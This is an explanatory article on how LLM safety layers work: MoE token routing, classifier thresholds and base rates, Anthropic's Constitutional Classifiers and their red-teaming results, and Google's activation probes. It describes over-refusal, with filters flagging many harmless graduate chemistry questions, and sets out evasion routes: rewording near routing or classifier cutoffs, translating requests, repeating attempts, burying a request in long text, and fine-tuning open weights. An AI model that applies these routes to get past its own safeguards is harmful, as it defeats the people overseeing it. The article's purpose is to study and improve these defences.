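# Safety filters and safety experts in large language models: how outputs are screened and risky requests routed

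## What safety layers and safety experts are

The companies that run large language models try to keep them from giving certain kinds of help, such as instructions for making a weapon. Much of that effort goes into training the model itself to refuse. Many systems also use a *safety layer*, a separate component around the model that screens requests or answers and can block, stop or redirect them. *Safety expert* is a looser term for one of the many parallel sub-networks inside a certain type of model. A sub-network may get this name because refusals turn out to depend on it or because a developer added it for that purpose.

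A score computed by some part of the system determines when safety layers and safety experts are used, and two requests that carry the same risk can get different scores. The main practical question about them is how often this happens and what the consequences are.

### One request, three places to act

Someone who asks a chat assistant "How do household cleaners produce poisonous gas?" may be a worried parent or may want to hurt somebody, and the wording doesn't show which.

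A safety layer can screen a question before the model starts to answer. A *safety classifier*, which is a model trained to score text for a defined kind of harm, scores the question, and the safety layer blocks it if the score is high enough. The same classifier or another one can also score the answer as it is generated and cut it off partway. Some classifiers use the main model's internal numbers, called activations, instead of its text; a small classifier of this kind is an activation probe. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists safety filtering as a product-level measure, separate from the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that change the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) makes the same distinction for two models whose weights anyone can download. Developers who download them get the trained refusals but not OpenAI's surrounding system,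 and OpenAI warns that some will need extra safeguards to match the protections around the models it serves itself.

An operator with more than one model can also use a *request router*, a component outside the models that decides which whole model answers a request. It could send the question about cleaners to a model with stricter training, or to a less capable one that answers instead of refusing, which is called *fallback*.

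Inside a *mixture-of-experts (MoE) model*, only a few of the many parallel sub-networks, or *experts*, in a layer process each token. A small network called the *token router*, or gate, scores the experts and selects the top few for each token. If the model's refusal to explain the chemistry depends on particular experts, it also depends on the router selecting them.

The word "routing" covers both request routers and token routers, which are easy to confuse. A request router makes one decision about a whole request, based on a rule or training target that an engineer chose. A token router makes a new decision for every token at every MoE layer. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 32 such layers, so a question of 20 tokens involves 640 separate choices of experts before the answer begins. The token router is trained together with the rest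 of the network, from the same training signal, and nobody specifies what each expert is for. No single expert can refuse a request, because an expert outputs a list of numbers, and a refusal is text produced after all the layers have run.

Ordinary refusal training, which does not use experts, begins after a model has learned to predict text. The developer first fine-tunes the model on example conversations in which the assistant refuses harmful requests. People or other models then grade its new answers, and reinforcement learning makes highly graded answers more likely, including refusals of harmful requests and useful replies to harmless ones.

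OpenAI trained gpt-oss with deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. The method does not control which parts of the network produce refusals, and further training can remove them. OpenAI acknowledges that determined attackers could fine-tune the released weights to get past the refusals, and that it could not add safeguards or revoke access afterwards.

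### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

The modern version of the layer comes from Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, who wanted networks with far more parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model) without a matching rise in computation. Today's language models are mostly transformers. A transformer layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each token by itself. An MoE layer replaces that one feed-forward network with several and puts a token router in front of them. For each token, the following happens:

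1. The token arrives as a vector *x*, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Mixtral) that encodes the token and what attention has gathered from the text before it.
2. The token router multiplies *x* by a learned matrix, which yields one score per expert.
3. The router keeps the *k* highest scores and drops the others.
4. A function called softmax turns the surviving scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
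5. Each surviving expert computes its own output vector, and the layer adds these vectors together in proportion to their weights.

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, write the result as

$$y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}(x)} G(x)_i \, E_i(x)$$

where $\mathcal{T}(x)$ is the set of the top *k* experts for this token, $G(x)_i$ is the weight of expert *i*, and $E_i(x)$ is that expert's output. Experts outside the set contribute nothing, so the computer can skip them. That is the whole economic point of the design. The larger gpt-oss model has 116.8 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion of them on any one token.

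For example, suppose a layer has four experts, A to D, the router gives them the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, and *k* is 2. Softmax raises the constant *e* to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72, 1.00 and 0.37, and divides each by the total of 11.48. The weights are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The router keeps A and B, and C and D do not run. The weights of A and B add up to 0.88, so the layer rescales them to sum to 1, which gives A 0.73 and B 0.27.

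Implementations differ in the order of these steps. *Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes softmax, then selection, then optional rescaling. Without rescaling, A and B would keep weights of 0.64 and 0.24, and the layer's output would shrink accordingly. Mixtral and gpt-oss select experts first and apply softmax only to the selected experts' scores. This gives the same weights as rescaling, 0.73 and 0.27, because rescaling cancels out the softmax total over all four experts.

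The selection step is a problem for safety because a small change in scores can replace one expert with another. Another token might have scores of 2, 0.52, 0.50 and −1. The router picks A and B, with weights of about 0.81 and 0.19. If changing an earlier word in the prompt lowers B's score from 0.52 to 0.49, the router picks A and C instead. B's weight falls from 0.19 to zero, and C's rises from zero to 0.18. If all four experts ran on every token, the same change would lower B's weight only from 15.2% to 14.8%.

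The effect of the swap depends on how much the outputs of B and C differ. If each expert output a single number, with 1 for A, 4 for B and −4 for C, a change of 0.03 in one score would lower the layer's output from 1.56 to 0.09.

Shazeer and colleagues wrote in 2017 that keeping only the top experts creates "some theoretically scary discontinuities", though they had not yet observed a problem in practice. They were working on language modelling and machine translation, where quality is averaged over a great deal of text and an occasional swap between two closely ranked experts does little harm. But someone trying to get around a refusal needs only one phrasing where the swap matters, and can search for it. Such phrasings may or may not be common. A single swap in one of dozens of layers may well have little effect on the output, but it may also change the scores in later layers and cause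 further swaps.

There is little evidence that experts divide work by subject, although their name suggests it. Jiang and colleagues counted which experts Mixtral used on different types of text at the first, middle and last layers. The distribution was very similar for physics and mathematics papers in LaTeX, biology abstracts and philosophy papers, and only marginally different for a set of synthetic mathematics problems. The choice of expert seemed to depend more on syntax. Indentation in program code went to the same experts every time at the first and last layers, and the word "self" in Python often went to a single expert. At the middle layer, neighbouring tokens also had the same top-choice expert between 24% and 28% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance.

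Shazeer and colleagues, working with a different type of network, described their experts as specialised by both syntax and semantics. Their router tended to pick the same few experts, which then got more training and were picked even more often, so the researchers added a penalty to spread its choices. Given that pressure in training, there is no strong reason to expect in advance that a chemistry expert or a refusal expert will form.

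Researchers have to look for safety experts, and their findings vary. Sun and colleagues report that safety-related queries rely on a narrow subset of experts. Siddiky (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, found that harmful and benign prompts share most of Mixtral's experts, but this is weak evidence because the study is a course paper with ten prompts per group.

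### Which models have experts

Many of the best-known open models use a mixture-of-experts design. The expert counts below for Mixtral and gpt-oss come from their developers' reports, and those for Alibaba's Qwen3 come from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). *Understanding and Leveraging the Expert Specialization of Context Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2025) gives the counts for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMoE and the small version of DeepSeek-V2. *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) gives those for Google's Gemma 4.

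| Model | Selectable experts per MoE layer | Picked per token | Always-on shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 2 | none |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | none |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 4 | none |
| gpt-oss-120b | 128 | 4 | none |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | none |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 128 | 8 | 1 |

A shared expert processes every token regardless of the router's scores, so changing the routing can't bypass it. Results from a model without shared experts may therefore not carry over to a model with them. The share of experts that run on each token also matters. Mixtral runs a quarter of its experts on each token, while gpt-oss-120b runs about 3% and leaves many more unused.

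It is harder to tell whether closed models use mixtures of experts. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly scoring of developers by Stanford's research centre CRFM and its partners, gave Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI no points for basic information about their models, a category that includes size and architecture. Despite its score, Google has disclosed some details of its architecture. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its technical report on that family, describes the models as sparse mixtures of experts. Google DeepMind describes Gemini 3 Pro the same way but doesn't give the number of experts or parameters. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the model's architecture.

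OpenAI built gpt-oss as an MoE model, but this does not establish that the GPT models behind ChatGPT are MoE models. Claims about experts in Anthropic's Claude are likewise guesswork without a statement from Anthropic.

Research on experts and refusal relies almost entirely on open models, because outsiders can record the router's scores and switch experts off. For example, *Defending MoE LLMs Against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses eight open models, ranging from 7 to 141 billion parameters. Safety layers, by contrast, usually belong to hosted products, so outsiders mostly depend on what the operator publishes or what they can infer by sending requests.

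### Thresholds, errors and base rates

A safety classifier usually outputs a score, say between 0 and 1, and the operator sets a *threshold* above which the system acts. A *false positive* is a harmless input that the system flags, and a *false negative* is a harmful input that it misses.

Suppose the classifier gives the would-be poisoner's question about cleaners a score of 0.7 and the worried parent's question 0.8, because the parent used the word "poisonous" twice. A threshold of 0.75 stops the parent and lets the poisoner through. At 0.65 the system stops both, and at 0.85 it stops neither. No threshold stops the poisoner and lets the parent through. Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other, and only a better classifier can reduce both.

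Models that refuse requests themselves make the same mistakes. *Over-refusal* means refusing harmless requests, usually because they resemble harmful ones. Google DeepMind calls these "unjustified refusals" and measures them with an automated test on borderline prompts. Its reviewers also manually checked the answers that accounted for Gemini 3 Pro's declines in the automated safety tests, and judged the losses to be overwhelmingly false positives or cases that were not egregious. Safety tests therefore contain errors too, and a small difference between two models' scores may come from grading mistakes.

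A safety classifier with low error rates can still be wrong about most of the requests it flags, because harmful requests are rare. For example, a service might receive a million requests, ten of them harmful, and use a classifier that detects 95% of harmful requests and flags only 0.05% of harmless ones. The classifier would catch nine or ten of the harmful requests but also flag about 500 harmless ones, so fewer than one in fifty flagged requests would be harmful.

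The same classifier's flags would be correct much more often if harmful requests were more common. If 1,000 of the million requests were harmful, it would catch 950 of them and still raise about 500 false alarms, so about two in three flags would be correct. A published false positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without some idea of how common harmful requests are, which operators seldom know precisely. For half the flags to be correct in the original example, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

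False positive rates that low are also hard to verify. If a developer tests a classifier on 1,000 harmless prompts and it flags none, they can conclude only that the true rate is probably below 0.3%, using the usual 95% confidence bound. At a rate of 0.3%, the classifier would block 3,000 out of a million harmless requests. Developers need many thousands of test prompts, or real traffic, to distinguish a good filter from one that blocks too many harmless requests.

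When only one flag in fifty is correct, suspending an account over a single flag would be indefensible. Sending the request to a more accurate classifier that uses more compute is much easier to justify. A *cascade* does this by running a classifier that needs little compute on all traffic and a better one on whatever the first flags. Fallback also reduces the harm of each mistake, since the parent at least gets some answer.

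The 95% figure also warrants caution because it describes a fixed set of harmful requests, whereas people who want a harmful answer can try again. A *jailbreak* is an input written to make a model answer what it is trained to refuse, and writing one often takes repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past the classifier, there would be a slightly better than even chance that at least one of fourteen attempts would get through. Real attempts are not independent. A classifier that catches one phrasing will probably catch similar ones, but the attacker learns something from each failure.

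### Consistency

*Consistency* means giving the same decision to inputs of equal risk that differ in wording, language, length or place in a conversation. It is separate from accuracy, and a filter can have a high average detection rate without being consistent. Suppose that nine-tenths of the harmful requests to a service are in English, and that its filter catches 99% of those and 59% of the rest. It catches 95% overall, the same as a filter that works equally well in every language. But an attacker can exploit the first filter's weakness by translating a request, which is about the easiest change to make.

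Consistency is useful alongside error rates because it indicates where errors cluster. It is of little use on its own, since a filter that never flags anything is perfectly consistent.

There are good reasons to expect inconsistency, including models' uneven ability across languages. On professionally translated exam questions, OpenAI measured 85.9% correct answers for gpt-oss-120b in Spanish and 62.4% in Yoruba, at the model's highest reasoning setting. These scores don't directly measure refusals, but a classifier built on a language model with a gap like that will have weaker knowledge and reasoning to draw on in Yoruba. Conversation length is another reason. Google DeepMind names jailbreaks and possible degradation over several turns as the two main risks for Gemini 3 Pro.

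Another reason is the hard cutoff. A threshold of 0.75 treats scores of 0.749 and 0.751 differently, just as the token router treated experts B and C differently when their scores were almost equal. Near the cutoff, trivial differences in wording decide the outcome. An operator can at least see a classifier's threshold, log the scores around it and move it, whereas an MoE model applies hundreds of cutoffs to a short question, and nobody set them with safety in mind.

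To measure consistency, a tester changes something about the input other than its risk and counts how often the decision flips. Keeping the risk fixed is the difficult part. A faithful translation of the question about cleaners clearly does so, but changing "which cleaners should I never mix" to "how do I get the most gas out of them" makes the request more dangerous, and a good filter should treat it differently. The effect of length is harder to judge, because a question at the end of a forty-page chemistry text may be more or less worrying than the same question alone, depending on what the text contains.

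## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: screening a conversation in stages

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has built two generations of a safety layer called Constitutional Classifiers. Both target one kind of harm, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The 2025 version scored the request and the answer separately. The January 2026 version scores them together and uses a cascade to save computation.

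### From written rules to a classifier

A *constitution* is a list of rules in ordinary language that sorts content into forbidden and allowed categories. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) includes one for chemical weapons. It forbids help with acquiring, producing or weaponising the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most strictly. It allows high-school chemistry, the properties of household products and laboratory safety, so the parent's question about cleaners would most likely be allowed. A request for help with counterfeiting money would most likely be allowed too, because the developers wanted this classifier to screen only for chemical weapons.

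Language models write most of the training examples. A "helpful-only" model, trained to be helpful but not to refuse, writes requests in every category and then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any accidental refusals. The developers multiply the remaining examples by having models translate, paraphrase or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and they add harmless requests from contractors. They then fine-tune a language model to distinguish harmful examples from harmless ones.

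The allowed categories in the constitution help the classifiers detect jailbreaks as well as prevent over-refusal. When Sharma and colleagues included training data from these categories, jailbreak detection improved by over 40%. This is probably because a classifier that gives ordinary chemistry questions high scores needs a high threshold to avoid blocking them, and more harmful content then scores below that threshold.

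A developer can change the policy by editing the text and generating new data, as Anthropic later did for biology with Claude Fable 5. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) takes the same approach to build a classifier with open weights, and its constitution lists legitimate contexts such as journalism, victim support and defensive analysis next to each forbidden behaviour. These classifiers learn from examples that another model generated to illustrate the rules, rather than applying the rules directly, and their decisions are hardest to predict on requests unlike any of those examples.

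### Separate classifiers for requests and answers

In the 2025 design, an input classifier scored the whole request before Claude answered. An output classifier then estimated after every token whether the complete answer would be harmful, and stopped the answer if the score passed a threshold.

The output classifier has to work token by token because chat assistants stream their responses, displaying text as they generate it, and can't take back what a user has already read. Sharma and colleagues found that in about 1.2% of 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the classifier would have stopped the response only after the user had received harmful information.

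The best-known results for this design come from two systems. The first was a prototype that Anthropic opened to outside *red-teaming*, in which people try to break a system to find its weaknesses. About 183 active participants spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours on it, competing for rewards of up to $15,000. None found a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a domain. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for a usable product.

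The second system used smaller classifiers, covered only chemical weapons and had a much longer list of allowed topics. It blocked over 95% of automatically generated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for Claude's own refusals. It raised the refusal rate on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by an estimated 23.7%. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the increase in refusals, about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, was not statistically significant.

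Anthropic then ran a week-long public demonstration on chemical weapons in February 2025. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Four got answers to all eight questions, and one of them used a universal jailbreak.

Some harmless users are also affected far more than the 0.38% average suggests. Sharma and colleagues ran the second system on chemistry questions from two exam sets. It flagged 1.5% of those from MMLU, a broad school and college test, and 26% of those from GPQA, a graduate-level test. Neither set asks for help with a weapon, so this is an inconsistency in the sense defined earlier, and it affects working chemists. Larger classifiers generally flagged fewer of these questions at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the smaller ones didn't know enough chemistry to tell a hard question from a dangerous one.

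Scoring the request and the answer separately left two weaknesses that more training could not easily fix. The meaning of an answer can depend on the request, which a classifier that receives only the answer cannot see. A request can also look harmless until the answer reveals its purpose. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers exploited both weaknesses.

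Such attacks tend to make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of the questions in GPQA's hardest subset under normal conditions, but 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. The gap between the two attacks worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that a better attack could preserve more of the model's ability.

### Scoring the answer in the light of the request

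The 2026 paper replaces both classifiers with one *exchange classifier*. This classifier first scores the request alone, as the old input classifier did. While Claude generates the answer, the classifier scores each new batch of tokens together with the request and everything generated so far. The computer stores the classifier's intermediate results for the earlier text, so it doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for every batch.

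Cunningham and colleagues applied their input classifier, which was already trained to judge whole passages, to the exchange, so they did not need a new training method. The new safety layer used about 50% more compute than the one it replaced, because the old output classifier was a small model and now a model the size of Claude Haiku 3.5 had to process every answer.

Scoring the whole conversation also makes it unclear what a flag refers to. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) addresses this with two labels for each category of harm, one for the user's intent and one for the content. A dangerous request that Claude refuses would get only the first label. Anthropic's classifier produces a single score, which is enough to decide whether to stop an answer but less informative for anyone reviewing the decision afterwards.

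### The cascade

To save compute, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade that starts with a less compute-intensive exchange classifier. A flag at this stage has no effect on the user except perhaps a short delay, so the developers could set the threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of their known attacks. About 10% of traffic went on to the second stage.

The first classifier took about a third as much compute to run as the second. If running the second classifier on everything takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade takes 0.33 for the first stage plus 0.10 for the second, or 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77% of that total, so any large further saving had to come from there.

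The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but only part of the saving came from staging. Cunningham and colleagues also switched to a newer model for the second stage, which alone cut compute threefold.

### A probe in place of the first classifier

The final system drops the first-stage language model and uses a *linear probe*, a very simple activation probe. Claude computes activations for every token anyway, and the probe turns them into a score with one multiplication per activation and a sum:

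$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b, \qquad p_t = \sigma(z_t)$$

Here $\psi_t$ is a single list of the activations from all of the model's layers at token *t*. $W$ holds one learned weight for each activation, and $b$ is a learned constant. The raw score $z_t$, called a logit, can be any number. The function σ converts it to a probability: a logit of 0 becomes 0.5, 4 becomes 0.98 and −4 becomes 0.02.

For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

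The probe is hard to train because each training example is a whole exchange with one label, harmful or harmless, but the probe has to give a usable score at every token, before the rest of the answer exists. A single wrong score above the threshold can interrupt a harmless answer. Cunningham and colleagues changed standard training in two ways to address this.

The first change is to average the logits over a sliding window of the last *M* tokens:

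$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

The researchers averaged the logits over a window of 16 tokens. Detection was best with a window of around that size and worse with much shorter or longer ones. Suppose that fifteen tokens in a harmless answer have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 8. Without averaging, that one token gets a probability of 0.9997 and the system stops the answer. The average over the window is −3.25, which gives a probability of about 0.04. Averaging also delays detection. If an answer turns harmful and the logits jump from −4 to 4, the average takes eight more tokens to reach zero. In live use, the system instead keeps a running average, which weights recent tokens more heavily and stores only one number.

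The second change concerns the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Many harmful exchanges begin innocently. Two conversations might share the same opening paragraph about laboratory equipment, after which one turns to weapons and the other doesn't. With an ordinary loss, the label "harmful" applies to every token of the first conversation and "harmless" to every token of the second, so training pushes the probe towards a score of 0.5 on a paragraph that is entirely harmless. Cunningham and colleagues weight the tokens instead:

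$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t} w_t \, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCE}}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}$$

The label *y* is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCE}}$ (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as the probability moves away from the label. The weights come from a softmax, the same function that token routers use, so tokens with high scores get nearly all the weight. The constant τ, which is set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favor those tokens.

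In an exchange with averaged logits of −4, −4 and 3 at three positions, the third position gets 99.8% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is about 0.06, because the low scores on the innocent opening hardly count. With equal weights, the loss would be 2.7, and training would push those early scores up. If the exchange is harmless, the false alarm at the third position gives a loss of about 3.0, compared with 1.0 under equal weights. The weighted loss therefore gives little penalty to low scores early in a harmful exchange and a large one to a single confident false alarm, which matches how a streaming filter behaves in use.

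Both changes helped on a test set of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, and combining them worked best. With all layers included, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. When all three were set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the probe did better than the small first-stage classifier and almost as well as the second-stage one. This is a clear improvement on earlier work at Anthropic. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had found linear probes comparable to a classifier 2% of the guarded model's size.

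The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so the chemists' problem from 2025 remains. The researchers also cut the test conversations at 20,000 tokens, so the test did not measure how the probe behaves on longer ones. Google's researchers studied that question for their own probes.

### Combining the probe and the classifier

In the final system the probe scores every exchange as Claude generates it. When its score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second-stage classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two logits:

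$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55 \cdot z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45 \cdot z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −3, the combined score is −0.25. With a cutoff of zero, Claude's answer would continue, even though the probe alone would have stopped it.

Keeping the probe's score in the final decision helps even when a better classifier is available, because the two make different mistakes. On the red-teaming exchanges, the probe and the separate classifier agreed less about which cases were most suspicious than two separate classifiers did. In the tests, a weighted average of the probe's and classifier's scores clearly outperformed either one alone. The researchers chose the weights on the same data they used to report the results, which makes the combination look slightly better than it is. Equal weights did nearly as well, though, so the gain probably doesn't depend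 on that choice.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* adds that a model's activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its output. This is plausible, since the attacker can't observe the activations of a hosted model. But the evidence is indirect, because neither the ranking comparison nor the red-teaming isolates the effect of attacks aimed at the probe.

Anthropic ran this system on production traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 as a *shadow deployment*, in which a system scores real conversations without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic for a second check, and the final score would have led to a refusal in 0.05% of all traffic. More than 99% of the escalated exchanges would therefore have gone through.

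Almost all of the system's computation comes from running the second classifier on 5.5% of traffic, because the probe adds almost none. This takes 0.055 units of computation, compared with 0.43 for the earlier cascade, which is the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. Combined with the earlier 5.4-fold saving, it means the system uses about one-fortieth of the computation of the single exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that guarding Claude Opus 4 with the system would add roughly 1% to computation.

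The weak point of any cascade is a false negative at the first stage. If a harmful exchange scores below the probe's threshold, the second classifier never processes it. The developers reduce this risk by letting the probe escalate about a hundred times more traffic than the system finally refuses. But the threshold is still a hard cutoff, so the system can treat two similar exchanges differently if their scores fall on opposite sides of it.

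### What the red-teaming can show

For each of the four systems, Anthropic paid outside participants to look for universal jailbreaks against eight CBRN questions. A language model graded the answers against a list of key points taken from an unguarded model's answers. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's answer. An attack that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions was classed as a *high-risk vulnerability*.

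Sharma and colleagues emphasize attacks that work on most questions because they imagine misuse by a non-expert who must complete a series of steps, each with a 95% chance of success given full help. With the partial help that their best red-teamer extracted, the chance per step falls to about 77%. Over ten steps, the chance of finishing falls from 60% to 7%, and the relative gap widens with every further step. They concede that the steps in a real project aren't independent, and that people can recover from errors by asking again, so a filter would help less than these figures suggest.

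The table gives the results from Cunningham and colleagues. The 95% intervals come from a standard calculation for rare events, which assumes that the finds were independent.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Per million queries (95% interval) | Compute, first system = 100 | Production refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 (10 to 32) | 100 | 0.073% |
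| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 (1 to 32) | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 (3 to 21) | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28) | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The counts are too small to establish the ordering of the rates. If the exchange classifier were no better than the old pair, chance would produce a result this favourable about a quarter of the time. The same calculation for the final system gives about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues describe the cascade's rate as matching the exchange classifier's, and the two are almost identical, but the intervals are wide enough that one could be several times worse than the other.

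Together, the three newer systems had 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design. Chance would produce a gap that large in their favour less than 5% of the time. This is moderate evidence that judging the request and answer together helps, but there is very little evidence about which of the three newer systems is the most robust.

Even that comparison is imperfect, because the guarded model changed along with the classifiers. The old pair guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the exchange classifier and the cascade guarded Claude Opus 4, and the final system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. An attack has to get past the model's own refusals as well as the filter, so a model with better refusal training would make its filter look stronger. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the classifiers matter far more than the model. The earlier study supports them.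 On a sample of red-teaming prompts, refusal training lowered the attack success rate only from 16% to 14%, while the two classifiers together lowered it to 0.5%. That result is for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and may not hold for later models.

The contest also changed between the second and third systems. Anthropic replaced half of the questions, gave participants sample questions with their grading criteria and raised the top reward to $35,000, all of which should have made attacks more effective. But it paid less for attacks that worked on only some of the questions, which may have led people to submit fewer of them. The published numbers don't show which effect was larger.

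Participants spent an estimated total of over 1,700 hours trying to break the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. No participant got the system to answer all eight questions in even half the detail an unguarded model gives.

### Refusals, outside experts and independence

Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design with newer thresholds, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic. The final system refuses about a third less than that rebuilt version, and slightly more than the two intermediate systems. Most of the reduction since 2025 therefore came before the probe and the cascade were added. The large and well-supported gain from the staged design is that it uses less compute.

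The paper defines the 0.05% as the share of all queries that the system would refuse, including any harmful ones it caught. That means it isn't strictly a false positive rate either, although Anthropic's announcement presents it as refusals of harmless queries. Requests for weapons help are presumably rare, so the false positive rate is probably close to 0.05%. The paper doesn't break this figure down by field, so readers can't tell what share of the refused queries came from chemists and biologists.

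A filter may also face stronger attackers than bounty participants. Cunningham and colleagues mention only in a footnote that expert red-teamers working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, the third system in the table, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. That result matters more than the difference between two and five finds. A contest in which nobody finds a universal jailbreak shows only that finding one is hard for the people who entered.

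Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the American and British governments' AI testing institutes also defeated several earlier versions of the classifiers, and that one universal jailbreak led the company to restructure the safeguards instead of patching them. The testers had access to the classifiers' scores and to internal documentation, which ordinary attackers lack.

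Everyone who wrote the 2026 paper works at Anthropic, which also ran the contest, wrote the constitution and chose the grading method. Cunningham and colleagues published it at ICLR, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference, but reviewers there don't repeat months of red-teaming. Anthropic has reported a good deal that counts against its own product, including the footnote on outside experts. But only Anthropic can measure the refusal rates and costs in production, and those figures describe a filter for weapons-related content, where the forbidden material is unusually specific.

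## One filter on different inputs: length, wording and language

Anthropic's classifiers screen for weapons-related content, which ordinary users seldom ask about. Cyberattacks are harder to screen for, because people defending computer systems ask about the same techniques as attackers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes activation probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and tested on nine kinds of input. The probes score only the user's input to Gemini 2.5 Flash, not the model's answer. This Google DeepMind work informed the probes now used in Gemini products, but the error rates below come from test sets.

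### Why a probe trained on short prompts can fail on long ones

Nearly all of the 3,175 training examples were short prompts. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, and the activations for many prompts of that length don't fit in the memory of the chips used for training. Training one probe on long prompts raised the training cost 22-fold. The researchers therefore wanted a probe trained on short prompts that still works on long ones. Whether a probe does so depends mostly on how it combines the scores of individual tokens into one score for the prompt.

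The simplest design is a linear probe that averages over the whole prompt. Suppose it gives each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request a logit of 8 and every other token a logit of −2. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is 3, and the system flags it. If the user puts the same request into 900,000 tokens of program code, the average is −1.999, almost the same as for the code alone.

An *attention probe* computes a weighted average instead, and learns which tokens should count most:

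$$f(S) = \frac{\sum_j e^{q^\top y_j}\,(v^\top y_j)}{\sum_j e^{q^\top y_j}}$$

Here $y_j$ is the activation at token *j* after a small neural network has transformed it. The learned vector *q* determines how much weight the token gets, and *v* determines its harmfulness score. The full probe adds up several such averages, called heads. If one suspicious token has an attention score $q^\top y_j$ of 8 and all the others have 0, it gets 2,981 times as much weight as each other token. That is 86% of the total weight in a prompt of 500 tokens, but only 0.3% in a prompt of 900,000.

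Taking the highest token score instead of an average avoids this dilution. Kramár and colleagues call their version MultiMax. However, every additional token adds another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, the probe would flag 0.05% of harmless prompts with 500 tokens and 59% of those with 900,000.

The design they selected for further tests combines the two approaches. It computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest. Text outside a window can't dilute a harmful passage inside it, and a single odd token causes a false alarm only if it outweighs its neighbours. They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, it tried about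 2,500 probe designs and arrived by itself at one similar to MultiMax.

### Results by type of input

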